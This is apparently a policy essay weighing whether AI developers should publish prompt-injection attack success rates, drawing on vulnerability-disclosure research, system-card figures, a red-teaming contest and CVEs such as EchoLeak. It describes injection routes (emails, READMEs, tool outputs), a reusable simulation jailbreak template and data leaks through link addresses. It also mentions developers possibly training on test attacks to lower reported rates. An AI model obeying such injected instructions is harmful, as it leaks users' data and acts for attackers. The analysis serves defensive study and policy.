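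One objection in their paper does apply to rates. They distrust informing users so that users can decide for themselves, because it only burdens people who have no good options. Bargury's case for openness about prompt injection relies on users making such decisions. But an agent's user usually does have options, such as withholding passwords, requiring approval for payments or keeping the agent off the open web. A rate for each surface helps users choose among these options, while the text of an attack mostly doesn't.

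### What attackers did after software flaws became public

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured how attackers respond to the disclosure of flaws in ordinary software. Their paper, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate visitors. They matched the traffic reaching 14 honeypots to 328 known flaws, in nine weekly samples between November 2002 and December 2003.

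Publishing a flaw before a patch existed increased attacks on decoy computers. A simple before-and-after comparison, with flaws that were still secret as the control group, put the increase at 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that allowed for differences between flaws, locations and periods put it at only 0.11. Both estimates depend on few cases, because attackers tried to exploit just 44 of the 328 flaws. They also measure attempted attacks rather than damage.

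Attackers moved faster when they had more technical detail. When a vendor released a patch along with the announcement of a flaw, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for an announcement alone. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched Symantec's antivirus records from 11 million real computers and found 18 flaws that criminals had exploited before the public knew of them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of those computers. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw rose by as much as a factor of 100,000.

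That is the most alarming number in this literature, but without a control group, nobody knows how far the attacks would have spread if the flaws had stayed secret. Some of the new files may also have been repackaged copies of old ones, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Their results also count against secrecy, because the first victims were exposed for most of a year to attacks they had no means of recognizing.

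Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared two policies in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). Under full disclosure, whoever finds a security flaw tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder tells the vendor or security companies before the public. They analyzed 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms and found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, especially when many other flaws were also becoming known. The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure.

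In a summary for LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that the attacks ended early because firms put countermeasures in place faster. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The comparison with agents is weak on this point, because an attacker has no reason to give up early if no countermeasure arrives.

More recent evidence suggests that attackers now need less help. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that recorded attacks on a Fortinet network product within six days of the release of working exploit code. According to figures from the company VulnCheck in Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, 29% of the flaws known to have been used in attacks in 2025 were first exploited on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024, so publication can't have started those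 attacks.

All these studies concern published flaws, and nobody seems to have measured attacks on an agent before and after its developer published a success rate. The model that Arora and colleagues use to explain attackers' behavior helps to show why the effects could differ. An attacker who launches *k* attacks expects a profit of

$$\rho\,k\,n(1-\theta)-C_0-c\,k$$

Here *n* is the share of computers with the flaw, *θ* is the share of those whose owners have patched it, and *ρ* is the value of a successful attack. *C*₀ is the cost of developing or obtaining the exploit, and *c* is the cost of each attack. For an agent, the success rate replaces *n*(1 − *θ*).

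Publishing a payload lowers *C*₀, which makes attacking more profitable for every attacker. Publishing a rate doesn't change the costs, but it corrects attackers' guesses about their chances. Suppose a payload costs $2,000 to develop, each hijacking is worth $10, and the attacker can send 10,000 emails for a total of $10. The attacker makes $2,990 at a success rate of 5% and loses $1,010 at 1%. Publishing a true rate of 5% would therefore attract attackers who had guessed 1%, while publishing a true rate of 1% would deter those who had guessed 5%. The total number of attacks could rise or fall, but a developer that publishes a high rate should expect more of them.

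The closest historical parallel to a published rate may be a public list of weak targets. Moore and Clayton (2011), in *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense*, studied websites that criminals had broken into and used for phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords. In at least 18% of the break-ins, the criminals found the site by searching the web for signs of vulnerable software. Sites that turned up in these searches were much more likely to be broken into again.

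Publishing a blacklist of phishing sites does not seem to have helped criminals find targets, even though a site that has been broken into once is often still vulnerable. Criminals broke into the listed sites again no more often than into sites whose addresses were shared only within closed groups of defenders, apparently because they already had a better way to find targets. Attackers who can test an agent themselves may have as little use for a table of rates, though a blacklist of individual websites is very different from a comparison of major products.

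### How far attacks carry over between models

An attacker has less reason to look for the weakest agent if one payload works on many of them. To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models and two others. Models that couldn't process images received a slightly smaller set. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

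Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time against the weaker models, but only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus 4.5.

An attacker who wants one payload that works on every model should develop it against the most resistant one, so the lowest published rate might be more useful to them than the highest. This would probably take many more attempts, since attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 about one-seventeenth as often as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 attacks are also a small sample, and participants could adapt what had worked on one model for another, which would make attacks seem to carry over more than they otherwise would.

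The contest's rates would also have misled an attacker who reused other people's attacks. Direct attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, but when the organizers replayed the collected attacks, more of them succeeded against Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier than against Gemini.

The organizers decided what to release roughly by level of detail. They published the rates for named models, descriptions of their 27 attack strategies, and short excerpts from attacks that used the three most successful strategies. They disclosed less about templates that worked almost unchanged in many situations. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation with a control panel. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper describes this template only in outline, to prevent misuse.

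The organizers kept most of the payloads from the public but offered to run the full benchmark for people who asked. They released only attacks that had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model. The rerun results support that choice for closed models, because attacks that work on weak models rarely succeed against strong ones. The filter gives less protection to people who use open models. Those models may be vulnerable to the same attacks, and a developer can't update copies already running on other people's computers.

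### Prompt injection on the public web

Evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers have not lacked information. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its staff looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so they used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page. People then checked the remaining passages.

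Most of the injections the researchers found were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarize a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and the people who wrote them mostly seemed to be experimenting.

Researchers had published working prompts for stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them on the pages it searched. It would be surprising if published success rates had helped attackers more, since a rate is less useful to them than a working prompt.

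However, the search had large gaps. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it would never include injections in private email. A search for familiar phrases will also miss attackers who avoid them, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to do so.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It attributes attackers' earlier lack of interest to the difficulty of writing injections and to the fact that hijacked systems often couldn't do anything valuable. It expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Automation increases the number of people who might act on a published rate, but it also makes probing easier, so the rate saves each of them less work.

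### A high rate and no remedy

Publishing a rate is most likely to do harm when the rate is high, applies to a particular surface and describes a product that the developer can't fix soon. Anthropic's 57.1% attack success rate for 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 on the desktop, with safeguards on, is an example. A criminal targeting someone who used that model as a desktop agent could learn from it that repeated attempts would probably succeed. Probing would eventually have shown the same thing, but Anthropic's test used a specially trained attacker and 200 attempts at each scenario, and few criminals would replicate that before choosing a plan.

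The same figure was at least as useful to the victim, who could move the agent to another surface, limit what it could open or require approval before it sent anything. These measures are inconvenient, but they partly remedy a weakness that has no technical fix. They work only if users read the figure and act on it. A large company's security team may do so, but an individual subscriber probably won't, and attackers have a stronger incentive than either to read it carefully.

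A developer could reduce the risk by publishing coarser figures, such as a band for each surface ("below 1%", "1% to 10%" or "above 10%"). Attackers couldn't then tell 12% from 57%, but buyers couldn't either, and the top band would still identify the weakest products, which is what attackers most want to know. Coarser figures work better for scenarios than for surfaces. A developer could report publicly that 18 of 40 coding scenarios broke, and name those scenarios only to customers who need the names.

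Delaying publication protects users only if something improves before the delay ends, which often happens with agents because developers replace models quickly. By the time Dziemian and colleagues published the 16.2% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2026, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. The collected attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the new model, compared with 45% against the old one. An attacker reading the paper would have learned most about a model that customers could already replace. But old figures are also less useful to buyers, and the model a figure describes could be replaced during a three-month delay.

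It therefore makes sense for a developer to briefly delay publishing a high rate on one surface when a specific improvement is on the way, such as a classifier due within weeks. If no improvement is planned, the delay leaves users exposed without their knowledge, while anyone can still estimate the rate by running a few hundred trials on the product.

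## Whether disclosure makes developers fix problems

Supporters of publication expect it to inform buyers and also to push developers to lower bad attack success rates. No study seems to have tested whether it pushes developers of AI agents this way, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of disclosure, starting with the disclosure of software flaws.

### Software vendors and patch times

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched secret flaws and publicly disclosed ones, using records from CERT, an American center that coordinates flaw reports, and the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch.

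If a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about ten weeks. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%, half would be patched in about four weeks. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw, which suggests that it matters who publishes.

The effect of publicity on patching speed is hard to see without statistical adjustment, because a simple comparison also reflects differences between the flaws. If researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors hurry to fix those, public flaws will look slow to be patched even if publicity helps. This could explain why the simple curve in The Shape of Code (2016), which plotted the four researchers' data from 2001 to 2003, seems to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up patches. The 2010 estimate adjusts for severity, but it can't adjust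 for everything that leads someone to go public.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used a similar method on data from government databases and vendors' websites and found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. Kenna Security (2020), which sells vulnerability management software, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. It found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. This doesn't directly contradict the finding about vendors, because Kenna looked at the security of corporate networks, where a vendor has to write the fix and a customer has to install it.

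These results apply only partly to attack success rates. When a software flaw becomes public, attackers can use it against the vendor's customers until the vendor patches it. A success rate helps attackers much less, so it is safer to publish, but the developer's need to act is also less urgent. The rate also doesn't identify a particular fault for engineers to repair. A developer can lower its rate, but if David C and Gavish are right about prompt injection, it can't eliminate the vulnerability as a vendor can with a patch.

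### Breach notification and identity theft

Laws that make companies tell people when their data is stolen are a second test of whether publicity improves security. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft*, used US Federal Trade Commission figures for 2002 to 2009 to estimate that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. However, a 2008 draft of the paper, quoted in HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008), reported no statistically significant effect, even after accounting for income, urbanization, the strictness of the law and trade between states.

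An effect of this size is hard to detect because the laws can influence only part of the problem. Romanosky and colleagues estimate that at most 35% of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches. Others come from stolen wallets and mail, which notification laws don't address.

A more recent article, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated these laws as if they only informed consumers. Some also require reports to regulators or credit agencies, and the laws differ in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to report. The article applies synthetic control to identity theft reports since 2000, comparing each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures followed a similar path. Comparing state by state suits the question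 better than a single average, because a notice that only consumers receive may affect a company less than one that also goes to a regulator with the power to fine it.

Even a clear fall in identity theft wouldn't show that companies had improved their security. Someone who learns that a thief has their data can freeze their credit or watch their bank account, which could prevent a theft even if the company changes nothing. Users of agents could similarly protect themselves by restricting what an agent can do. But a breach notice goes to a particular person about a particular loss, whereas an attack success rate appears in a long technical document that most users never open. After a breach, the company also has to pay for notices and possibly lawsuits, so it has a reason to avoid another one even if no customer leaves. Publishing an attack success rate has almost no consequences for a developer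 beyond its reputation.

### From a published rate to a safer agent

Reputation can affect a developer's behavior in several ways, most obviously through lost customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers who each pay $1,200 a year, and it publishes an attack success rate much worse than its competitors' rates. If 2% of customers see the figure and half of those switch, the developer loses $1.2 million a year. Avoiding that loss would justify a new safeguard costing $1 million a year but not one costing $5 million. The result depends heavily on how many customers see the figure.

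Some large customers may be starting to ask developers for numbers on agent security. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that procurement teams were beginning to do so, but it gave no examples. In its later comparison of four developers, it suggested that buyers' requests to vendors require tests with an adaptive attacker and an attempt by outsiders to break the product. It also advised buyers to set a maximum attack success rate for their own tests and not to use any agent that exceeds it. These recommendations are weak evidence of what buyers actually do.

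The evidence that developers compete on these figures is better. In May, Anthropic reported a one-week contest in which attackers didn't know which model they were facing. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while competitors' models ran as customers get them. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 had outperformed all comparable models. In July, Anthropic pointed out that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The system card for OpenAI's next flagship model, published in September, included a test by Gray Swan, which had also tested Claude models, and showed a large improvement over Sol.

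The timing is consistent with a race between the two companies, but OpenAI had another reason to add harder tests, since its old ones no longer gave it much information. This kind of competition also affects only companies that want to be compared. Developers in the AI Agent Index that publish nothing face little pressure from it unless their customers begin to ask why.

An attack success rate also gives a developer's engineers a target. When Anthropic tested its browser protections on Claude Opus 4.5, the old safeguards lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while new ones lowered it to 1.4%. For the older Sonnet 4, the old safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 10.7%, and the new ones lowered it to 2.0%. Because the models and the test stayed the same, the new safeguards must have caused nearly all of the extra reduction. Without such a test, the engineers might not have known how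 little the old safeguards helped.

This is good evidence for measuring attack success rates, but the engineers would have learned the same thing from an unpublished figure. Publication could still help them argue for more staff or a later release date, because their managers know that outsiders will see the result.

Insurers could reward a lower attack success rate with lower premiums. The hypothetical shopping agent described earlier costs its owner an expected $5,000 a year at a success rate of 0.5%. At 0.25%, the expected loss is $2,500, so an insurer could charge up to $2,500 less and be no worse off. But that saving goes to the customer, and the developer gains only if cheaper insurance attracts customers. The insurer would also need to know how often agents are attacked and how much each hijacking costs. Wallsten and Oh Lam forecast that insurers will adopt a published standard. If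 they do, they could also ask for attack success rates privately, as large customers can, while small customers and competitors depend on publication.

### The browser rate across Claude models

Anthropic's browser results are consistent with the idea that disclosure makes developers fix problems, but they don't establish it. In the test that Anthropic reported in May 2026, with no safeguards in place, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 40.0% against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat described this as a rate that falls with each generation. Anthropic also publishes more of these figures than its competitors do.

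The table gives per-attempt rates from the May and July cards, with thinking on and safeguards off, roughly in order of release.

| Model | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 12.71% | 12.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 2.34% | 0.46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% |
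| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% |

The attack success rate in the browser fell from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the coding rate tripled and the desktop rate rose about 15-fold. Anthropic published all three rates, so publication alone doesn't explain why only the browser rate improved.

The desktop result is harder to reconcile with the claim that disclosure makes developers fix problems. Anthropic had already used the same automated attacker in the card for Opus 4.7, so it had a public result to beat, and the next model did much worse. The browser test was new, built because Opus 4.8 had reached nearly zero on the previous one, so the 50.7% was probably not a public figure that anyone had spent months trying to lower. The figures customers had seen for older models, such as 8.0% for Opus 4.5, were much lower and came from easier tests.

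The test also favored Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7, because professional attackers developed their injections against Opus 4.7 before Anthropic tried them on the other models. Part of the fall from 40.0% to 31.5% may therefore come from the choice of target. The series also starts with Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different product line that Anthropic described as somewhat weaker overall than Opus 4.6, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 reflects a difference in the kind of model as well as the passage of time.

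Attack success rates did not keep falling steadily in other models. Mythos 5's rate in the browser was about five times that of Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 then did far better than any earlier model on sale. These jumps seem more likely to have come from particular training decisions than from steady public pressure.

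At least one such decision is public. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic removed some training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents because it had found that this training contributed to misaligned behavior in Opus 4.7. Anthropic credits the change with ending the problematic behavior that earlier models showed when running a simulated business, though Opus 4.8 also ran the business less successfully. The change may also have weakened the model's resistance to injections, which would explain the coding and desktop results without publication playing a part.

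There is also no comparison group for the Claude models in the table, because Anthropic publishes its rates and nobody can tell how the models would have done if it didn't. Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3, yet Gemini 3 Pro resisted the attacks from the public competition much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That comparison has the same bias, since some of the attacks were written for the older model, but it suggests that models can become more resistant without a published rate.

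A better study would follow the research on breach laws and compare developers that start publishing rates at different times, if any do. An outside tester could run the same attacks on every developer's models from before and after each developer starts publishing, and check whether those that had started improved faster than those that hadn't yet. Even then, only a very large effect would be detectable, because there are only a handful of large developers and their models change a great deal with every release.

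### How publication can backfire

A developer under pressure to report a low attack success rate can lower it without making its agent much safer. The simplest way is to train the model on the attacks in the test, or on close copies. OpenAI runs this risk by using GPT-Red for both training and testing, while Anthropic tries to avoid it in its browser test by keeping the test environments out of training.

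A test can stop revealing an agent's weaknesses even when the developer reports the results honestly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview without safeguards succeeded in only one of 148 cases on an earlier browser test, but in 14.0% of environments on the test that replaced it in May. For Opus 4.8, the rate was nearly zero on the old test and 62.8% of environments on the new one. If a rule had required Anthropic to keep using the old test, the company could have truthfully reported a rate near zero in May, and customers would have known less about the product than they do now.

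Lowering the attack success rate can also make an agent less useful. An agent that ignored every instruction in every document would never fall for an injection, but it couldn't follow a recipe or fill in a form either. With safeguards on, coding attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted the increase because the new model less often mistook harmless content for an attack. Customers may well prefer that balance, but a requirement to publish only the success rate would make the new model look worse. Also publishing the share of harmless material that an agent wrongly rejects would reduce the incentive to block too much.

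Developers can also stop reporting a measure. Anthropic stopped reporting direct injections by users, saying that attacks by third parties were the more relevant threat. VentureBeat found the reasoning sound but noted that the change made it harder to compare results from year to year. OpenAI similarly ended its connectors series when it judged the test too easy. Neither company appears to have been hiding a bad result, since each gave a reasonable explanation, but outsiders have little other evidence to judge by.

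On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. In the same card, Anthropic called the benchmark less informative because its latest models had largely saturated it. That explanation is good, and Anthropic published the worse score and added a harder test, the live contest, which suggests it wasn't discounting the benchmark because its new model did worse. The timing can still look suspicious. The July card also had no live contest result for Opus 5. Anthropic said it was still setting up a contest and would add the result later, so customers who chose the model at launch did so without that information.

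The last danger is that publication hurts the developers that report the most. Anthropic's May card ran to 244 pages and covered four surfaces. VentureBeat put 31.5%, the highest per-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser test, in its headline and noted there that the rate applied before safeguards engaged. The article defends Anthropic, arguing that the figure looks like a liability but is the most solid evidence any of the four developers offered. But someone who saw only the headline would have learned that Anthropic's agent was easy to hijack, and nothing about Google's, for which no comparable figure existed.

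More detail also gives critics more evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic paid too little attention to its desktop results. With safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against 57% of scenarios, up from 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The criticism is fair and useful, and nobody could have made it if Anthropic had published only an average.

Good results bring good publicity, such as The Decoder's headline about Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browser test. This coverage rewards a low rate rather than openness, and a developer can get a low rate from an easy test. Still, bad publicity has not stopped the companies that already publish. Anthropic published browser rates measured without safeguards again in July and September, and OpenAI published more in September than it had in April.

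### Whether a common standard removes the penalty

Supporters of a reporting requirement reply that publishing attack success rates hurts a developer only because reporting is optional. Suppose one developer publishes a rate of 5% on a hard test, while its competitors, whose agents would score 10%, publish nothing. Careful buyers assume the worst about the silent companies and choose the developer that published. Other buyers see a single alarming number and avoid that developer. If publishing gains it 1,000 careful buyers and loses it 3,000 of the others, it would do better to publish nothing, even though it has the safest product.

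If every developer has to publish its result on the same test, both kinds of buyer compare a 5% attack success rate with a 10% one, and the safest product benefits. The developers that lose customers are then the ones with worse results, which is the purpose of the policy. Requiring everyone to publish is a good answer to unequal reporting, which is why a developer that already publishes might welcome it.

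Whether disclosure makes developers fix problems depends on whether their tests are equally hard. If each developer can choose its own attacker, a requirement to publish removes the disadvantage of reporting but not the disadvantage of testing thoroughly. A company that hires skilled attackers will look worse than one that replays last year's injections, and requiring both to publish might sharpen the contrast by putting their figures side by side. A standard also wouldn't protect a company that publishes more than the minimum. If the rules covered only browsers and code, a developer that also reported a high attack success rate for desktop use would be in the position Anthropic was in last May.

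A single test for everyone also gives every developer the same target to train against. Results would be harder to compare in the third year than in the first, because by then a low rate might mean mainly that developers had trained for the test. Testers can limit this by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly. They would need to run the old and new versions of the test together at least once, so that readers can see how much of a change in the rate comes from the test itself. This would shift some control over the results from developers to whoever keeps the secret attacks.

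## What vulnerability reports and bug bounties already reveal

Software companies have disclosed security flaws for decades without a common test. A researcher reports a flaw, the company fixes it, and a public catalogue lists it. Many companies also pay for such reports through bug bounties. If buyers could already learn from these channels how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, a duty to publish attack success rates would add little.

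### The path of a software flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The vendor's security team tries to reproduce the flaw, and if it succeeds, engineers start on a fix. Many researchers publish after 90 days even if the fix isn't ready, because a vendor without a deadline can leave a report unanswered for years.

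The flaw also gets an identifier in the CVE catalogue, so that news articles, patches and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Large vendors can assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. The vendor, the staff of a government database, or both then rate the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory to tell customers which versions have the flaw and what to do about it.

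Governments want more companies to work this way. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on setting up disclosure programs, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. The US National Security Agency and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands helped write it.

### EchoLeak

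Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could make Copilot leak private data by sending its user an email. The user didn't have to click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw as an extended version of a familiar one, already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaks through a link's address.

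According to the GCVE database (2025), Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on April 9 and published the entry on June 11, when the fix was in place. At least 131 days had passed since Aim Labs reported the flaw, well over the usual 90. Customers learned of the flaw only after it was fixed, which is how coordinated disclosure should work if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

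Microsoft's one-sentence description attributes the flaw to "AI command injection" that could let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The entry has a dash in place of the affected version number because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. For ordinary software, the version number is the most useful part of the record because it tells customers whether they need to update.

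Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high". Both rated the ease of exploitation at 3.9, but they disagreed about the impact. Microsoft judged that the attack could alter some data as well as reveal it, and that the damage could spread beyond the component with the flaw. The database assumed neither. CVSS adds impact to ease of exploitation, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the damage spreads:

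$$1.08\times(4.7+3.9)\approx 9.3\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 3.6+3.9=7.5$$

Neither calculation includes how often the attack works. The closest measure in CVSS is "attack complexity", which can only be low or high. Low means that an attacker can expect the attack to succeed repeatedly, and both scorers chose it for EchoLeak. An injection that works one time in 50 fits neither category well, since each attempt will probably fail but an attacker can easily send a thousand emails. If Microsoft had chosen high complexity, its score would have been 7.5 instead of 9.3.

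The GCVE record also includes a percentage that a reader could mistake for a success rate. It comes from EPSS, a model that estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days, whether or not they succeed. On November 16, 2026, EPSS put that chance at 7.2% for EchoLeak, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 17 months earlier.

### What a patch removes

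A missing permission check is an ordinary bug even when the software belongs to an agent. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) studied CVEs in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. One of these flaws was in an Anthropic tool that lets a model work with code repositories. The person setting it up could restrict the tool to a single repository, but the tool didn't properly check whether a requested file was inside that repository. Anthropic fixed the check in a new version, which protects anyone who installs it from this flaw even if attackers can easily manipulate the model.

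Another flaw in the same tool shows how such bugs combine with prompt injection. The tool passed text from the model into system commands without sanitizing it, so an attacker who could influence that text, for example through an injection, could run commands on the user's computer. The patch fixed the flaw but didn't make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. In a test, it would lower the attack success rate only for attacker goals that depended on the flaw.

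Data leaks like EchoLeak are also partly fixable. Willison blames them on a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A vendor can block a particular way out with ordinary code, and the attack then fails even if the model follows the malicious instructions. But an agent that can't send anything out is not much use for answering email, so the vendor usually has to leave it some ways to send data.

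The CVE process fits least well when the flaw is the model's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions, though such flaws do sometimes receive identifiers. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, lists one CVE for malicious instructions hidden in a project's README file and another for an agent that trusted instructions in a tool's response. Two more concern attackers who supply a project's coding standards and so lead the agent to write insecure database code. A developer could stop the README attack by removing hidden comments before the model reads the file, but the agent might still follow the same instruction in visible text.

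More flaws have turned up in Microsoft's Copilot products since EchoLeak. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists a data leak in Copilot Studio called ShareLeak and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, each with its own CVE. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious web addresses and false entries in Copilot's memory to leak data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. On December 5, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click attack methods, together called ReLeak.

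The list supports Bargury's complaint that calling an injection fixed gives users false confidence, although the products differ and some of the flaws may have little in common beyond the brand. Even if each fix fully stopped the attack that prompted it, a customer who read every advisory would still not know how likely the next attack was to work.

CVEs are also hard to apply to agents because a CVE describes a flaw in a particular product, while an agent's weakness may exist only in one customer's setup. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents as they run, so the conditions behind a failure may never have occurred in testing. If a hijacking depends on a certain model, two connectors and broad permissions, it's unclear which company should file the CVE.

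### How many agent flaws receive a CVE

There seems to be no official count of agent flaws in the catalogue, and the unofficial counts differ widely. He and colleagues searched for MCP flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 records. They removed duplicates, withdrawn entries, incomplete records and the many cases in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. That left 24, of which 11 were in MCP servers, the programs that give a model access to a tool. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, the security company Trend Micro counted 102 CVEs in MCP servers, 95 of them from 2025. Search terms and filters probably explain more of this ninefold difference than the software does.

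Most of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues found are familiar kinds of software bug. In 18, the software failed to check its input properly, and in four it had inadequate access control. The researchers distinguish such flaws from prompt injection, and note that attackers can exploit many of the server bugs without involving a language model. Vendors or vulnerability databases rated 21 of the 24 as high or critical, perhaps because these programs often have broad access to files and databases.

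In August 2026, security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the nonprofit OWASP's list of risks to language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A buyer who judged agents by their CVEs would learn a lot about the software around the model but much less about prompt injection.

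Severity scores are also often missing. Trend Micro found 6,086 CVEs related to AI of any kind, and only 3,257 had a score.

### A catalogue under strain

The number of CVEs of all kinds is growing quickly. Researchers and vendors reported 48,244 in 2025, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find flaws. By mid-September 2026, the year's total had passed 67,000. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, about twice the 2025 figure, and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

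The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the program under a US government contract that nearly lapsed in 2025 before it was extended. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role in the program into law through the annual defense bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026).

CISA published a plan to improve vulnerability records in September. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found that experts supported the plan's aims but doubted the plan itself. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that a growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the affected product, so a company's tools can't match the flaw to its installed software. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck complained that many of the proposed quality measures already exist but nobody publishes them, which is also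 the complaint against developers who measure attack success rates and keep them private.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, can no longer analyze every vulnerability submitted to it. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) says its staff added details such as severity scores and product lists to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized the most important flaws, such as those attackers are known to have exploited. The others stay in the database without NIST's analysis unless somebody requests it and NIST has time. In August, the agency asked the public how to modernize the database (Edwards, 2026).

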